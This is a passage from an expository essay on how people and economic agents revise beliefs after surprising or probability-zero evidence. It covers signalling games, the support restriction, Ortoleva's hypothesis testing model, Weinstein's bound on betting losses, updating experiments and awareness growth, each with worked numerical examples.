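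The detective based her second prior on the fact that Drew's alibi would be easier to fake than a hospital record. But if she can judge which alibi is more likely to fail, she may also be able to say roughly how likely each failure is. She could then have given Drew 0.003 and Foster 0.001 from the start and needed no second prior. A ranked list is most useful when she can compare remote possibilities with one another but cannot say how remote they are.

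## In a game, must a player who has become certain stay certain?

In a game, a player's evidence about the others often consists of their moves, which they choose knowing what she will infer, whereas none of the detective's evidence was chosen to influence her beliefs. Economists call what a player privately knows about herself her *type*. In equilibrium, everyone correctly predicts what each type will do, so a single move can rule a type out. A player who has ruled out a type may then see a move she expected from nobody, and must decide whether to reconsider that type.

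The standard example is Michael Spence's model of the job market. Nöldeke and van Damme (1990) use a simple version in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, where an able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1. Education adds nothing to what they produce, but a year of it costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker only 1/2. Firms cannot see a worker's type, and competition makes them pay what they expect her to produce. In one equilibrium, less able workers skip college and earn 1, while able workers study for a year and earn 2. A less able worker who also studied for a year would gain nothing, because she would be left with 2 − 1 = 1. Nobody in this equilibrium leaves college after six months, so Bayes' rule does not determine what firms should believe about someone who does.

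### Beliefs after a move that nobody expected

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires each player to do the best she can given her beliefs, and to form those beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever it applies. The weakest versions allow any belief after a move that had probability zero. According to *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme 1991), they even let two players with the same information explain the move differently. This freedom produces many equilibria. For example, if firms assume that anyone with less than 18 months of college is less able, able workers will study for 18 months, because a wage of 2 minus a study cost of 0.75 is still better than a wage of 1. The same reasoning supports any length of study from one year to two.

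David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* is stricter. It assumes that players make every possible mistake with some small probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies. A player's beliefs must be the limit of those the rule gives as these probabilities shrink to zero. Suppose half of all workers are able, and that able workers leave after six months by mistake with probability ε and less able workers with probability ε². The probability that someone who leaves then is able is ε/(ε + ε²), which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. If we swap the two error rates, it tends to 0. All firms must therefore draw the same conclusion about a worker who leaves then, but it can be either that the worker is able or that the worker is less able.

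Kreps and Wilson also explained the idea informally, without relying on players making mistakes. A surprised player turns to another hypothesis about how people have been playing, much as the detective turned to her second prior. But this explanation can conflict with the one based on mistakes. Van Damme reports that *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) contains a game in which no sequential equilibrium has beliefs that all come from such hypotheses.

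### Never dissuaded once convinced

Neither kind of equilibrium prevents a player from bringing back a type she has ruled out. Many economists therefore add the *support restriction*, which requires a player who gives a type probability zero to keep it at zero for the rest of the game. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called this "Never Dissuaded Once Convinced". Bayes' rule already guarantees it after moves with positive probability. The restriction extends the constraint to null evidence, but only for beliefs about types, since the constraint always fails for the unexpected move itself.

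In *Only Time Will Tell*, Starkov (2020) finds the restriction reasonable because players collect more evidence over time and never forget the evidence that led them to rule a type out. Osborne and Rubinstein asked why a player who has become certain of her opponent's type should be free to change her mind, when nobody allows this in games where the types are known from the start. Van Damme mentions that the restriction is also practical because it lets economists solve the game backwards, using the current beliefs as a summary of everything that has happened.

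It also excludes equilibria that rest on harsh threats. Kaya (2009), in *Repeated signaling games*, showed that when a player's type never changes and everyone sees all her actions, a strong type can separate from a weak one through any of a large class of signal sequences, some of them complex. A worker who has already proved her ability might have to keep proving it, because firms would treat any lapse as a sign that she was less able after all.

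Osborne and Rubinstein's comparison is not quite fair, however. When types are known from the start, the certainty comes from the rules of the game. Here the player became certain by relying on what she expected each type to do, and a later move can show that those expectations were wrong.

### Too much pooling

In Spence's model, workers commit themselves to a length of study before firms make any offers. Suppose instead that they decide month by month, and that only able workers enrol. After one month, firms are certain that a student is able. Under the support restriction, nothing she does can change their minds, so she will earn 2 even if she leaves immediately. But then a less able worker can also enrol for a month, at a cost of 1/12, and earn 2. So less able workers will enrol too, and a month at college will not show firms that a student is able.

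Starkov generalises this argument to games in which a better reputation always benefits the player who is signalling, and the time between moves is very short. With two types and the support restriction, the weak type has a positive probability of taking any action that the strong type takes. The weak type can still reveal itself by dropping out at random over time. Players who remain look increasingly likely to be strong, but this never becomes certain. With more than two types and a further assumption about their preferences, only the weakest type can separate in a way that matters to its payoff. Starkov applies this to Apple, which has defended its App Store against monopoly charges by pointing out that it never raised its commission. Persistently low prices can suggest that a firm lacks monopoly power, but they cannot prove it.

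Nöldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, call the restriction "rather dubious on a-priori grounds" and object that it generally imposes "too much" pooling, where different types behave alike. They suggest that equilibria that violate it may reflect genuine reputation effects. Without the restriction, firms can conclude that a student who leaves after six months is less able and pay her a wage of 1. Able workers then finish the year, and less able workers don't enrol.

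There is a reason for this inference. A less able worker gains by enrolling and leaving after six months if firms then pay her more than 1.5, since she would otherwise have 1 and has spent 0.5. An able worker gains only if they pay more than 1.75, since she gives up 1.5 and has spent 0.25. A lower wage is therefore enough to tempt the less able worker, and the same is true for any departure before the end of the year. Nöldeke and van Damme use such comparisons to select an equilibrium when workers can commit themselves.

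Starkov answers that the firm and the worker have reason to renegotiate. Once a firm is sure that a student is able, the rest of her course is a waste, and both would gain if she started work at once. But if firms were known to make such agreements, less able workers would enrol to get one, and the firm's certainty would no longer be justified.

The support restriction does not always prevent full separation. Starkov's theorem assumes firms care only about their immediate profit, but Nöldeke and van Damme let firms look ahead in their study of the labour market. They found plausible equilibria in which firms make no acceptable offer for some time after a worker enrols. If workers are allowed to study for a year, these equilibria approach the original one as the time between offers shrinks. In the original equilibrium, only able workers study, and they do so for a year.

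Separation is also easier to defend if people change. In *Repeated Signalling and Reputation* (Roddie 2008), a worker's ability can change between periods, and every level is always possible in the next one, so she has to prove herself again each time. A firm that was certain she was able in January can doubt it in February without breaking the constraint, because the two beliefs are about her ability at different times.

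### The worker who came on the second Saturday

Van Damme gives a shorter example, also due to Nöldeke and van Damme, that has no equilibrium under the support restriction. We can illustrate it with a factory and invented payoffs. A worker is either fit or has a bad back, and his supervisor thinks the two equally likely. On each of two Saturdays he can come to work or stay at home. If he comes, the supervisor gives him heavy or light duties, and she wants to give heavy duties to a fit man and light duties to an injured one. An injured man is better off at home than at work, whatever his duties. For a fit man, a Saturday is worth nothing at home, £10 with heavy duties and £40 with light ones. The supervisor can learn about the worker's back only from his choices.

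An injured man will stay at home both times, and a fit man will certainly come on the second Saturday, when he has no further reason to pretend. A fit man therefore only has to choose whether to stay at home on the first Saturday to seem injured. In equilibrium he can't, because the supervisor would expect the trick. She would know that anyone who came only on the second Saturday was fit and would give him heavy duties, leaving him with £10, whereas he is sure of at least £20 if he comes both times. So in the only possible equilibrium, fit men come both times and injured men never come.

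In that equilibrium, the supervisor is certain that a man who stays at home on the first Saturday is injured. If he then comes on the second, his total depends on whether she changes her mind:

| Fit man's choice | If she stays certain he is injured | If she decides he is fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes both times** | £20 | £20 |
| **Comes only the second time** | £40 | £10 |

The support restriction requires her to stay certain and give him light duties. Every fit man would then stay at home on the first Saturday, so the equilibrium would fail. To sustain it, she must give heavy duties with probability at least 2/3 to a man who comes only the second time.

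Van Damme thinks it quite natural for her to change her mind. After the first Saturday, she has no evidence that anyone has departed from the equilibrium, so she draws the usual conclusion. On the second Saturday she does have such evidence, and only a fit man could have had a reason to mislead her.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, give a general way to describe her reasoning, using conditional probability systems to represent players' beliefs. A player *strongly believes* something if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain for as long as the evidence is compatible with it. Suppose the supervisor strongly believes that the worker is rational. A rational man with a bad back would never come, but a rational fit man might have stayed at home first in the hope of light duties. So when the worker comes, she concludes that he is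 fit. She cannot remain certain both that he is rational and that he is injured, and the support restriction makes her give up her belief that he is rational. That might be the better choice if she thought that injured men were much more likely to come by mistake than fit men were to try the trick, but it is hard to see why she should always have to make it.

The problem arises in other games too. Madrigal, Tan and Werlang (1987), in *Support restrictions and sequential equilibria*, found that equilibria satisfying such restrictions often fail to exist, and that the restrictions may exclude very salient equilibria. Without the restrictions, every finite game in which players remember their own moves and what they have learned has a sequential equilibrium. Starkov accepts the criticism, describes what equilibria under the restriction must look like if they exist, and gives examples in which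 they do.

Battigalli and Bonanno (1997) state a weaker rule, under which a person continues to regard a state as impossible unless her new information excludes every state she considered possible. Whether this rule requires the supervisor to stay certain depends on what a state specifies. If it specifies only whether the man is injured, his arrival does not exclude the state she considered possible, and she must stay certain. If it also specifies what he does, the only state she considered possible was "injured, and stays at home twice". His arrival excludes that state, so she may conclude that he is fit. The second description is better, because his behaviour was her only evidence about his back.

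### A judge who has ruled out the truth

In these games the players agree at the start about which types are possible. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, studies persuasion when the listener has ruled out something the persuader considers possible. A lawyer's client has suffered damage of $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000. The lawyer gives these amounts probabilities of 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1, which we can assume are correct. The judge is certain that the damage is either $0 or $2,000, and gives these amounts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. He awards whichever amount he thinks most likely, and the lawyer wants the highest award on average. She can design an investigation by choosing how likely each piece of evidence is for each amount of damage, but she must disclose whatever it finds.

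Like the detective, the judge has a second prior, which he uses if he sees evidence that his first one ruled out. In this example, this second prior is the same as the lawyer's. He could not apply the support restriction after such evidence, because the evidence excludes both amounts he thought possible.

When two people start with the same support and agree on how likely the evidence is in each state, either one's posterior determines the other's. Here the lawyer's posterior still determines the judge's, but the judge can hold the same posterior while the lawyer holds very different ones. The judge's posterior also can never give positive probability both to an amount in his original theory and to one outside it. If the evidence leaves $0 or $2,000 possible, he continues to exclude the other two amounts, and if it rules out both, he abandons his theory.

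The lawyer can exploit this to hide the amounts the judge has excluded. Suppose he has excluded $1,000. She can arrange for evidence that always appears when the damage is $1,000 and very rarely when it is $2,000. On seeing it, she is almost certain that the damage is $1,000, while the judge is certain that it is $2,000. If she reduced that small chance to zero, he would switch to being certain that it is $1,000.

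She therefore has to decide when to confirm his theory and when to disprove it. If the damage is $0 or $2,000, she does best to produce evidence that makes the two equally likely in his eyes, as often as she can. We assume that he awards the larger amount when two are equally likely. He then awards $2,000 in all the cases where that is the damage, which have probability 0.15, and in an equal share of the cases where there is none. This contributes 0.3 × $2,000, or $600, to the average award under each of these strategies:

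| Strategy when the damage is $1,000 or $3,000 | Contribution of these cases | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| **Always confirm his theory** | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| **Always disprove it** | $900 | $1,500 |
| **Combine the two** | $1,200 | $1,800 |

If she always confirms his theory, he awards $2,000 in all these cases, which have probability 0.5. If she always disproves it, she can make $1,000 and $3,000 look equally likely with probability 0.2 and get $3,000, but in the remaining cases, with probability 0.3, he awards only $1,000. By combining the two, she still gets $3,000 with probability 0.2 and hides the remaining $1,000 cases among the $2,000 ones. (The figures of $1,600 and $1,800 are limits that she can approach but not quite reach, since hiding requires a small chance of the same evidence when the damage really is $2,000.)

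The judge's mistake does not necessarily help the lawyer. Galperti gives an example in which the persuader would be better off if her audience shared her theory from the start, and the same is true of this lawyer. If the judge shared her prior, the lawyer could produce one piece of evidence, with probability 0.3, that made $0, $1,000 and $3,000 equally likely, and another, with probability 0.45, that made $0, $1,000 and $2,000 equally likely. In the remaining cases, $1,000 would be more likely than $0. The average award would be $900 + $900 + $250, or $2,050. The actual judge's posterior can never give positive probability to both $0 and $1,000, so the lawyer cannot use either piece of evidence to the same effect.

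## When should a surprise make a person replace the prior?

The judge in Galperti's example gives up his theory only when the evidence rules it out completely. Most people lose faith in a theory sooner. An investor whose economic model gave a financial crisis a tiny probability may well distrust the model once a crisis arrives, even though Bayes' rule still applies and requires her to keep using the model. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2010) turned this reaction into a rule, the *hypothesis testing model*. Under this rule, a person can raise a probability from zero after evidence she had thought possible.

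### Testing a prior

A doctor sees a patient with a fever and assumes that he has not been abroad. On that theory, she gives flu probability 0.98, pneumonia 0.02 and malaria 0. Her alternative theory is that he has just come back from the tropics, in which case the probabilities would be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. She weights the theories by how plausible she finds them, giving the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. Ortoleva calls such weights a *prior over priors*. She also has a threshold, here 0.05, for how improbable the evidence must be before she questions her theory.

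She then proceeds in four steps:

1. Before any evidence arrives, she adopts the theory with the greatest weight as her prior and ignores the others.
2. When evidence arrives, she looks up the probability that her prior gave it. If this is above the threshold, she conditions on the evidence as usual and stops.
3. If it is at or below the threshold, she goes back to all her theories, multiplies each one's weight by the probability it gave the evidence, and picks the theory with the largest product.
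4. She conditions that theory on the evidence.

Suppose a reliable test rules out flu, leaving pneumonia or malaria. A person's first theory gave this result a probability of 0.02, which is below the threshold, so she moves to the third step.

| | Not been abroad | Back from the tropics |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight before the test** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Probability of the test result** | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | 0.018 | 0.05 |
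| **Pneumonia and malaria after the test** | 1 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

She adopts the second theory, and her probability of malaria rises from 0 to 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, it would have stayed at 0 and she would have become certain of pneumonia.

A surprise alone is not enough to make her change theories. A rival must also explain the evidence well enough to overcome its lower weight. If she had given the second theory a weight of only 0.03, its product would have been 0.015, less than the first theory's 0.0194. She would have kept the first theory despite its poor forecast and concluded that the patient had pneumonia.

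The threshold determines when the constraint can fail. If it is zero, she follows Bayes' rule whenever she can, and the constraint fails only after null evidence. Dominiak and colleagues show that the ranked lists of priors described earlier are a special case of this version. With a positive threshold, the constraint can also fail after evidence that had a small positive probability, as it did here. It may still hold, since her new theory may rule out everything the old one did.

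### Why not use all the theories at once?

An ordinary Bayesian with the same two theories would have averaged them from the start. Her prior would have been 0.932 for flu, 0.038 for pneumonia and 0.03 for malaria, and after the test she would have given malaria 0.03/0.068, or about 0.44. She would have obeyed the constraint, because malaria never had probability zero. The doctor breaks it only because she set the second theory aside. She gave malaria probability zero to simplify, whereas the detective gave Drew probability zero out of conviction about an alibi.

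Ortoleva admits that using one theory at a time looks irrational, but he thinks it is realistic and gives several reasons why people might do it. Working out what a theory implies takes effort, and people tend to neglect small probabilities. They may also prefer simple theories. This preference can improve their forecasts, since Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson showed that people who consider very complex theories may fit them too closely to past data.

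The first of these reasons seems the best, but it justifies ignoring the second theory only while little depends on it. If the doctor had to decide before the test whether to stock a malaria drug, she would judge it useless, because her working prior gives malaria zero probability for convenience. Yet by her own weights 3 per cent of such patients have malaria. The hypothesis testing model would not help her with this decision, because it corrects such a zero only after a surprise.

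### The axiom behind the model

The doctor violates dynamic consistency, because the test makes her want bets on malaria that she would have turned down in advance. Ortoleva therefore replaces it with an axiom called *Dynamic Coherence*. The axiom applies to any sequence of events A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which learning each event would make a person certain of the next, and learning the last would make her certain of the first. It requires her to have the same preferences after learning Aₙ as after learning A₁.

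The axiom is meant to prevent cycles in the doctor's beliefs. Suppose she would be certain of pneumonia on learning that the patient had flu or pneumonia, of malaria on learning that he had pneumonia or malaria, and of flu on learning that he had flu or malaria. Each piece of evidence would make her certain that the next was true, and the third would make her certain of the first, but she would reach a different diagnosis after each. The axiom rules this out even when all three pieces of evidence have prior probability zero, a case in which dynamic consistency doesn't restrict her beliefs. It also allows many changes of belief that dynamic consistency forbids.

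Ortoleva proved that a person satisfies this axiom, consequentialism and the usual axioms of expected utility exactly when the hypothesis testing model describes her. If she also satisfies dynamic consistency, her threshold can be zero.

Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, objects that the model puts almost no restriction on how a person forms her beliefs. Suppose that whatever she learns, she gives positive probability to every state compatible with it. Learning A can then make her certain of B only if A is part of B. If events form a circle, with each making her certain of the next and the last making her certain of the first, they must all be the same event, so Dynamic Coherence holds trivially. The model can fit any posteriors she might have. To fit them, we give her a separate theory for each piece of evidence, which makes that evidence certain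 and leads to the posterior we want. We then set the threshold just below 1 and make the weights nearly equal, with slightly more weight on the theories for broader evidence.

Ortoleva requires that one theory always win outright in the third step. Without this requirement, we could give equal weight to every possible prior, and any reaction to any evidence would count as choosing one of the tied winners. But the construction with nearly equal weights meets the requirement, so Weinstein's objection stands. The model makes definite predictions only when we have independent grounds for the theories and the threshold. The doctor's case is plausible because of the obvious connection between the tropics and malaria, and that connection doesn't come from the axioms.

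### How surprising is surprising enough?

With a threshold of 0.05, the doctor ends up giving malaria a probability of 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.01 she ends up certain of pneumonia. The axioms do not determine the threshold, and a small difference in it can change her diagnosis.

Whether she keeps her theory can also depend on whether she applies the threshold to each new result or to all the evidence together. Suppose her theory gives one result a probability of 0.2 and a second result, given the first, a probability of 0.2 as well. Neither is below 0.05, but together they have probability 0.04. If she tested her theory afresh after each result, she would keep it, but if she received both at once, she might not. Luo and Qian show that the model avoids this problem if her threshold changes as she learns. After a first result with probability 0.2, she should use 0.25 as the threshold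 for the second, since 0.2 × 0.25 is 0.05. In their example, a threshold of 0.02 doubles to 0.04 after news that had a probability of one half. They proved that the order in which she receives information then doesn't affect her final beliefs, provided the pieces don't contradict each other.

But if the threshold applies to all the evidence together, the probability of any record eventually falls below it as the record grows. Any particular sequence of five tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/32, or about 0.03. After the fifth toss, someone with a threshold of 0.05 who keeps track of the whole sequence will therefore question the theory that the coin is fair, whatever the tosses were. From then on, the threshold has no effect, and she uses whichever theory has the highest weight given the evidence.

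Replacing the prior can help when it rules out the truth. Conditioning could never lead the gambler with the wrong coin to its true chance of heads, 0.8. If she had kept 0.8 in reserve as a rival theory with a weight of one in a thousand, she would have come to favor it after about 68 typical tosses, as quickly as if she had included it in her prior. The model does not help someone who never thought of 0.8.

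It can also mislead her if she has too many rivals. Suppose she gives the fair coin a weight of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 equally among 32 theories, one for each possible sequence of five tosses, under which that sequence was certain to occur. Each rival has a weight of about 0.019. After five tosses, the fair coin's product is 0.4/32, or 0.0125, while the rival that matches the sequence keeps its full 0.019. She will therefore abandon the fair coin whatever the sequence, although each sequence had a probability of only 1/32. An event with low probability is a good reason to look for another explanation only if she did not already have an explanation for every possible outcome.

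### Moving to the nearest alternative

A person might stay as close as she can to her prior instead of keeping other theories in reserve. In *Inertial Updating*, she considers all the probability distributions that fit the evidence and moves to the one nearest to her prior. She may have her own measure of distance, as long as no other distribution is as near to her prior as the prior itself. Whether what she had ruled out stays ruled out depends on this measure.

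One suitable measure is

d(Q) = − the sum over all states s of √(P(s) × Q(s)),

where P is her prior and Q a candidate for her posterior. A state with prior probability zero contributes nothing to the sum, so moving probability to it never brings Q closer to P. Minimising this distance gives the same result as Bayes' rule whenever the evidence had positive probability, and the doctor ends up certain of pneumonia. After null evidence, every candidate is equally distant and she needs a further rule. The measure belongs to a large family that all lead to Bayes' rule, so the constraint does not depend on measuring change by relative entropy.

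With ordinary straight-line distance, the person instead takes the probability of everything the evidence excludes and divides it equally among the remaining states. The test excludes flu, which had 0.98, so the doctor adds 0.49 each to pneumonia and malaria and arrives at 0.51 and 0.49. She raises null states whenever the evidence leaves them possible and excludes anything that had positive probability, even if the evidence is no surprise. If a test had ruled out pneumonia, as she expected, she would have raised malaria from 0 to 0.01, and it is hard to see why that result should make her think of malaria at all.

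A third measure makes her condition the sum of her prior and some second distribution, which might reflect what she would like to be true. If the second distribution is the one for a patient back from the tropics, malaria gets 0.3/0.52, or about 0.58. (Taken literally, this measure would move her halfway to the second distribution before any evidence arrived, so that case needs an exception.)

*Inertial Updating* proves that this approach rests on the same axioms as the hypothesis testing model. From the doctor's choices alone, we could not tell whether she had replaced one theory with another or moved to the nearest distribution under some unusual measure of distance. Weinstein's objection therefore applies to both models, and a person who can choose any measure of distance can justify nearly any change of mind as a small one.

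The same framework includes a well-known model of biased updating by the economist David Grether. In its simplest form, a person raises each of her prior probabilities to some power before conditioning. A power below 1 makes her neglect how likely things were beforehand, and a power above 1 makes her exaggerate the differences between her prior probabilities. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so whatever she ruled out before the evidence stays ruled out after it. Evidence that people overreact to news therefore does not by itself show that they violate absolute continuity.

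### News about what is more likely

Sometimes a surprise does not rule anything out. In an example from *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022), Alice believes that a new virus is less contagious than SARS. She then sees her neighbour, a respected doctor, taking precautions at least as strict as those people took against SARS. She had no view about how the neighbour would behave if the virus were dangerous or if it were harmless, so she cannot apply Bayes' rule to what she saw. But she takes it to mean that she is at least as likely to catch the new virus as SARS.

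Zhao's rule covers news of the form "A is at least as likely as B". If the person already agrees, she changes nothing. If she thought A less likely but possible, she moves probability from B to A, keeping the proportions within each event and leaving all other probabilities unchanged. Zhao derives the rule from three axioms. The main one requires that the order of two pieces of news not matter if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. A further axiom requires her to move no more probability than necessary. Her new distribution is then the closest to her prior, in relative entropy, of all those that fit the news. For example, someone who thinks a die is fair and learns that a 1 is at least as likely as a 3, 4 or 5 combined will raise the 1 from 1/6 to 1/3, reduce each of the other three to 1/9, and leave the 2 and the 6 at 1/6 each.

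This rule always obeys the constraint. If A has prior probability zero, the person leaves it at zero and removes all the probability from B, as if she had learned that B was false. If B also had probability 1, she cannot do this, so she ignores the news. Zhao's reason is that the prior provides no basis for dividing probability among the parts of an event that had none.

Suppose that, instead of the test result, the doctor gets a specialist's opinion that malaria is at least as likely as pneumonia. If she had given malaria 0.001 and pneumonia 0.02, she would have moved both to 0.0105. But she gave malaria zero, so she also reduces pneumonia to zero and becomes certain of flu. If the specialist says that malaria is at least as likely as flu and pneumonia combined, she ignores the remark. A sensible doctor would take either remark as a reason to reconsider her zero. Zhao is right that her prior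 does not tell her how to divide probability within an event that had none, but her list has only one form of malaria, so she only needs to decide how much probability to give it.

### What a change of prior costs

A bookmaker can exploit someone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule, as one did with the detective. Weinstein asks how much such a person stands to lose if she departs from it only rarely. In Weinstein's example, she believes that a coin is fair and then sees it land heads 100 times in a row. If she kept that belief, she would still put the chance of heads on the next toss at one half. If she had allowed for a biased coin from the start, a long run of alternating heads and tails would convince her that the coin was fair and the tosses independent. To follow Bayes' rule sensibly, she would have had to think of every such pattern in advance.

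Weinstein therefore lets her keep a simple prior and replace it when something odd happens. Let α be the probability, according to her original prior, that she will ever replace it, and let L be the most she could lose in total on bets made after replacing it. Then no set of bets she accepts can guarantee her a loss of more than α × L. If α is 5 per cent and she limits her total losses after the change to $100, her largest sure loss is $5.

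The proof uses her original prior to calculate the expected value of the bets she accepts before and after any change of prior. The earlier bets have an expected value of at least zero, because she was conditioning when she accepted them. A change has probability α, and she loses at most L on the bets she accepts after it. Her expected loss on all the bets together is therefore at most α × L. She can't be certain to lose more than that, because her expected loss would then also be more.

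For the doctor, the limit is exact. She will give away a £1 ticket on malaria before the test and buy it back for 60p if the test rules out flu. Her original prior gave that result a probability of 0.02, so Weinstein's limit is 0.02 × 60p, or 1.2p. The bookmaker can make sure of this amount in the same way as with the detective. In exchange for this exposure, she avoids being certain of pneumonia in a situation where, by her own weights, the patient has malaria 44 times in 100. That seems a very good bargain. (Weinstein assumes for simplicity that every possible history has positive probability, but the proof of the limit does not use this. If she changes her prior only after null evidence, α is zero and so is the sure loss, as in the earlier betting arguments.)

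The limit applies to any change of prior. A doctor who responded to the test by switching to a theory based on astrology would be just as safe from the bookmaker, but would lose a great deal in other ways. So the result removes an objection to replacing a prior, but gives no reason to adopt any particular new one.

It also requires α to be small, which a low threshold in Ortoleva's model does not ensure. The person with 32 rival theories about five tosses had a threshold of 0.05, but she was certain to change her mind, so her α was 1. Statisticians have the same problem when they test many hypotheses and report whichever result looks significant. Weinstein proposes that she set a total allowance, such as 5 per cent, and decide in advance which future observations would make her give up her prior. Suppose that after 20 alternating tosses she decides to abandon her belief that the coin is fair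 if the next ten alternate as well. A fair coin would do that about one time in a thousand, so this decision uses about 0.1 percentage points of her allowance. If the total used by her decisions stays within the allowance, whatever sequence of tosses occurs, then α is at most 5 per cent. She needs to keep track only of the decisions she has made, and need not foresee every pattern that might later make her suspicious.

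### Experiments on surprising evidence

People react strongly when a signal contradicts what they have come to expect. *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?* (Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2021) reports four online experiments that recruited 2,061 people and analysed the answers of 1,482 who had broadly understood the task. Each participant watched six price changes of an asset that was either good or bad. A good asset's price rose with probability 0.7 and fell with probability 0.3, and a bad asset's did the reverse. After each change, participants estimated the probability that the asset was good.

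Since a rise and a fall are equally informative, a fall should undo the effect of the rise before it. In the first experiment, when a fall interrupted a run of rises, participants lowered their probability by 13.71 percentage points on average, although the last rise had raised it by only 3.00. Under Bayes' rule, both changes would have been about 7.7 points. When a rise interrupted a run of falls, participants raised their probability by 14.28 points, although the last fall had lowered it by only 5.98. When rises and falls alternated, the changes came much closer to cancelling out.

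This looks like the hypothesis testing model, but the contradictory signals were not that unlikely. Even someone certain that the asset was good should have expected a fall three times in ten, so the threshold would have to be above 0.3 to explain the reaction. Kieren and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible. Participants processed each further confirming signal faster and spent longer on a signal that broke the run, so they might have overreacted without considering another theory.

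An experiment with 323 participants, mostly students at University College London, gives better evidence that people change theories. In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) asked them to guess which of two equally likely values, 0 or 100, an object had. One participant saw a coloured ball that indicated the right value with probability 0.7, then stated a probability. A second participant saw only this statement and gave her own probability. She then saw a ball herself and gave another.

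By Bayes' rule, her own ball should carry the same weight whether or not it agrees with her first answer. Participants gave it about the right weight when it agreed and too much when it disagreed. If someone at 65 per cent sees a contradictory ball, Bayes' rule takes her to about 44 per cent. If she also loses all trust in the first participant, she drops to 30 per cent. De Filippis and colleagues think that participants did something like this, switching to a theory that the first participant had misunderstood the task. In a control treatment, 36 people saw both balls themselves, so they had nobody else to distrust, and the asymmetry disappeared.

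They then tested this explanation with 56 people by asking the second participant which colour the first had seen. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of the answer should lower their confidence only to about 87 per cent after seeing a ball of the other colour, because this is quite common. Someone who is certain should not lower it at all. Participants lowered their probabilities substantially. This supports the idea that they replaced one theory about the first participant with another, but not that they needed a rare event to do so, since two balls differ in colour 42 per cent of the time.

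Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Competing Models*, studied the choice between theories more directly. They gave participants two accounts of how a signal might have arisen and told them what each implied, so participants only had to combine the two. In about a third of the answers, participants relied entirely on the account that fitted the signal better, and only 8 per cent of answers followed Bayes' rule. In another 18 per cent, participants used both accounts but kept their original weights, as if the signal carried no information about which account was right. More than 40 per cent of participants used the same rule in all seven tasks. In a further study, participants relied on the better-fitting account in 44 per cent of answers, whether or not they knew how likely each account was beforehand.

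Many people therefore choose one theory after seeing the evidence, as in Ortoleva's third step. But they did this with ordinary signals, and the consequences can be worse than Weinstein's result might suggest. Suppose an investor thinks an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. One adviser says that a good asset's price rises 90 per cent of the time, another says that a good asset's price falls 90 per cent of the time, and both say that a bad asset's price is equally likely to rise or fall. If the price rises, the first adviser's theory fits better, and it implies that the asset is good with probability 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. If the price falls, the second adviser's theory fits better, and the probability is again 0.64. She becomes more confident whatever happens, so a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her for 50p that pays £1 if the asset is good, then sell it back to her for 64p after the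 price moves. If she had trusted both advisers equally and used Bayes' rule, she would have stayed at one half. In Aina and Schneider's data, participants gave an answer for each of two possible signals, and in about half of these pairs both answers were on the same side of the prior, so the prior could not be an average of them.

None of these three experiments tests the constraint, because participants knew that every signal and every value was possible. Two others were designed to come closer, using a story about stolen jewels. In *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017), participants read about several suspects, one of whom seemed almost certainly innocent, and rated how likely each was to be guilty. They then learned that the seemingly innocent suspect had a strong motive. The paper concedes that an experiment cannot establish whether someone's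 prior was exactly zero or just extremely low, so it instead tests whether the ratios between participants' answers fit Bayes' rule.

Asking people for a number does not solve this problem. In the London experiment, after people saw a single green ball, 13 per cent of their answers were exactly 100. Taken literally, these participants had ruled out a value that still had a 30 per cent chance of being right, but some of them may only have meant that they were fairly confident. An experimenter could try to create a genuine zero by telling participants that something is impossible, but if she then showed it to them, they would realise she had lied and have reason to doubt everything else she had told them.

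## What if the evidence concerns possibilities no one had considered?

The doctor had a second theory to use when the test ruled out flu, but the detective has no theory that includes Evans, the lodger nobody mentioned. Until she hears of him, she has given him no probability, not even zero, so the constraint doesn't limit the probability she should then give him. But hearing of him may also change what she thinks of the others, who did have probabilities. Coming to recognise possibilities that were not among the events one had probabilities for is called *awareness growth*, and theories of it are mostly about what should happen to these older beliefs.

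### Extending the prior, then conditioning

In an example of Piermont's, a patient knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms. Based on their frequencies, he assigns probability 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor then tells him that new research has found two variants of C, C1 and C2, and that C2 produces markers his tests did not find. So he has learned that he has A, B or C1. To update by Bayes' rule, he needs a prior probability for that event, but he has none because he had never heard of C1.

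Under Piermont's rule for such cases, *extended Bayesianism*, the patient first extends his prior to the new events without changing the probability of any old event. He then conditions the extended prior on what he has learned.

| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the call** | 1/2 | 1/4 | none | none |
| **Extended prior** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **After conditioning** | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

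The evidence has probability 7/8 under the extended prior, so conditioning multiplies each surviving probability by 8/7. He could have split C unequally, which would have given A any probability between 1/2 and 2/3, but always twice that of B.

The patient may take both steps at once and never have the middle row in his head. Piermont therefore also describes the rule by two conditions that mention only the prior P and the posterior Q. On a finite space, the patient follows extended Bayesianism, on evidence that was not impossible, exactly when these hold for all old events E and F such that E lies wholly inside the evidence:

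1. If P(F) = 0, then Q(F) = 0.
2. P(E) × Q(F) ≤ Q(E) × P(F).

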